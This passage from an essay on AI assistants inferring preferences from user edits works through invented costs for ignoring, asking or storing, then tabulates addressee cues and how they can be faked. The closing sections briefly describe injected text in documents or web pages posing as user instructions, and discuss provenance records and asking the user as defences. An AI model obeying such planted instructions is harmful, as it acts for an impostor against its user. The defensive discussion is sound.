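Edits are harder to interpret than complaints because users usually don't explain them. If a user changes "Dear Ms Okafor" to "Hi Ada" in a draft, she may prefer informal greetings, or Ada may be a friend. Many assistants save short notes about a user and give them to the model in later conversations, so a wrong conclusion from one edit can affect many later emails.

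A note also has to specify the circumstances in which it applies. "Uses *Hi* with Ada" is much safer than "prefers *Hi*", and a system that leaves out the circumstances to save space in effect has a genericity bias. Saraswat and colleagues' system partly guards against this by storing the conditions of each apparent error, such as the type of background noise and the speed of the speech, but no recordings or transcripts. It also merges overlapping patterns and drops rare ones, so one unusual evening shouldn't permanently change its behaviour.

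### Ignore, ask or store

The following illustration uses invented costs. A user changes the greeting in a draft, and the assistant can ignore the edit, store it as a standing preference, or ask her about it. Storing a preference she doesn't have costs 4, because the wrong greeting will keep appearing. Missing a real preference costs 1, because she will have to make the edit again. Asking costs 0.3 for the interruption. Let p be the probability that she meant the edit as a lesson, which the assistant could estimate in the same way as a child who infers that he is being taught. The expected costs are

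ignore: p × 1

store: (1 − p) × 4

ask: 0.3

Ignoring has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 0.3. Storing has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p) × 4 is less than 0.3, which means p is above 0.925. The assistant should ask when p is between 0.3 and 0.925.

| Probability that the edit was a lesson | Cost of ignoring | Cost of storing | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
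| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Store |

If the assistant couldn't ask, it should store the edit only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.8, ignoring and storing the edit have the same expected loss, and asking is most useful, reducing that loss by 0.5. If asking itself carried a loss of more than 0.8, perhaps because the user had already answered several questions that morning, the assistant should never ask.

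Suppose p, the probability that the user has a standing preference, is 0.2 after the first edit, so the assistant ignores it. The user then makes the same change in an email to somebody else, which is three times as likely if she has the preference as if she doesn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, so p is now 0.43 and the assistant should ask. If it couldn't ask, three more edits like this would raise p to 0.95, and it could store the preference. If the user writes "I always start with *Hi*", the assistant doesn't need to ask or wait for more edits.

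The example assumes that she has a standing preference if and only if she meant to teach it. Real users often have preferences they never think of teaching. A user who changes every greeting without thinking about the assistant still gives it good evidence of what she likes. In such cases, the assistant should base its decision on the probability that the preference exists. The user's intention still matters, because a person who is teaching will choose a typical case, while an incidental edit may come from an unusual one.

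### Which cues can be faked

Most of the cues a baby uses to recognize that he is being addressed have some counterpart in deployed assistants. The table also covers redundant effort, meaning work that makes sense only if someone is supposed to learn from it, such as the pause in the milk carton demonstration.

| Cue for a child | Counterpart for an assistant | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| His name | A wake word, or "ChatGPT" in a group chat | A television can produce it by accident, and anyone can write it in a document |
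| Eye contact | A long look at a device or virtual figure | Hard to fake from a distance, but people glance at things without meaning anything |
| Infant-directed speech | Louder, slower speech | A recording can reproduce it, and people also use it with each other |
| An adult who waits and responds to him | A user who waits for an answer, then says "stop" or repeats the request | A file can't respond, but a live impostor can, and silence is ambiguous |
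| Redundant effort | An explanation with an edit, or a phrase such as "from now on" | Very easy to fake in writing, where an extra sentence costs almost nothing |

A text assistant can't see who is speaking, so the best substitute is a reliable record of where each message came from. The words in an email can't change that record if the software keeps it separately, but the record only helps if the model uses it.

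Responding in turn is also fairly hard to fake. The text of a web page was written before the assistant read it, so it can't respond to a question about its meaning. Csibra's prisoner knocked when he heard tapping in the wall. Similarly, an assistant that finds an unexpected instruction on a web page can ask the user in the chat whether she wants it carried out. This works as long as the assistant asks her directly and doesn't reply to the source of the message, where an impostor could say yes.
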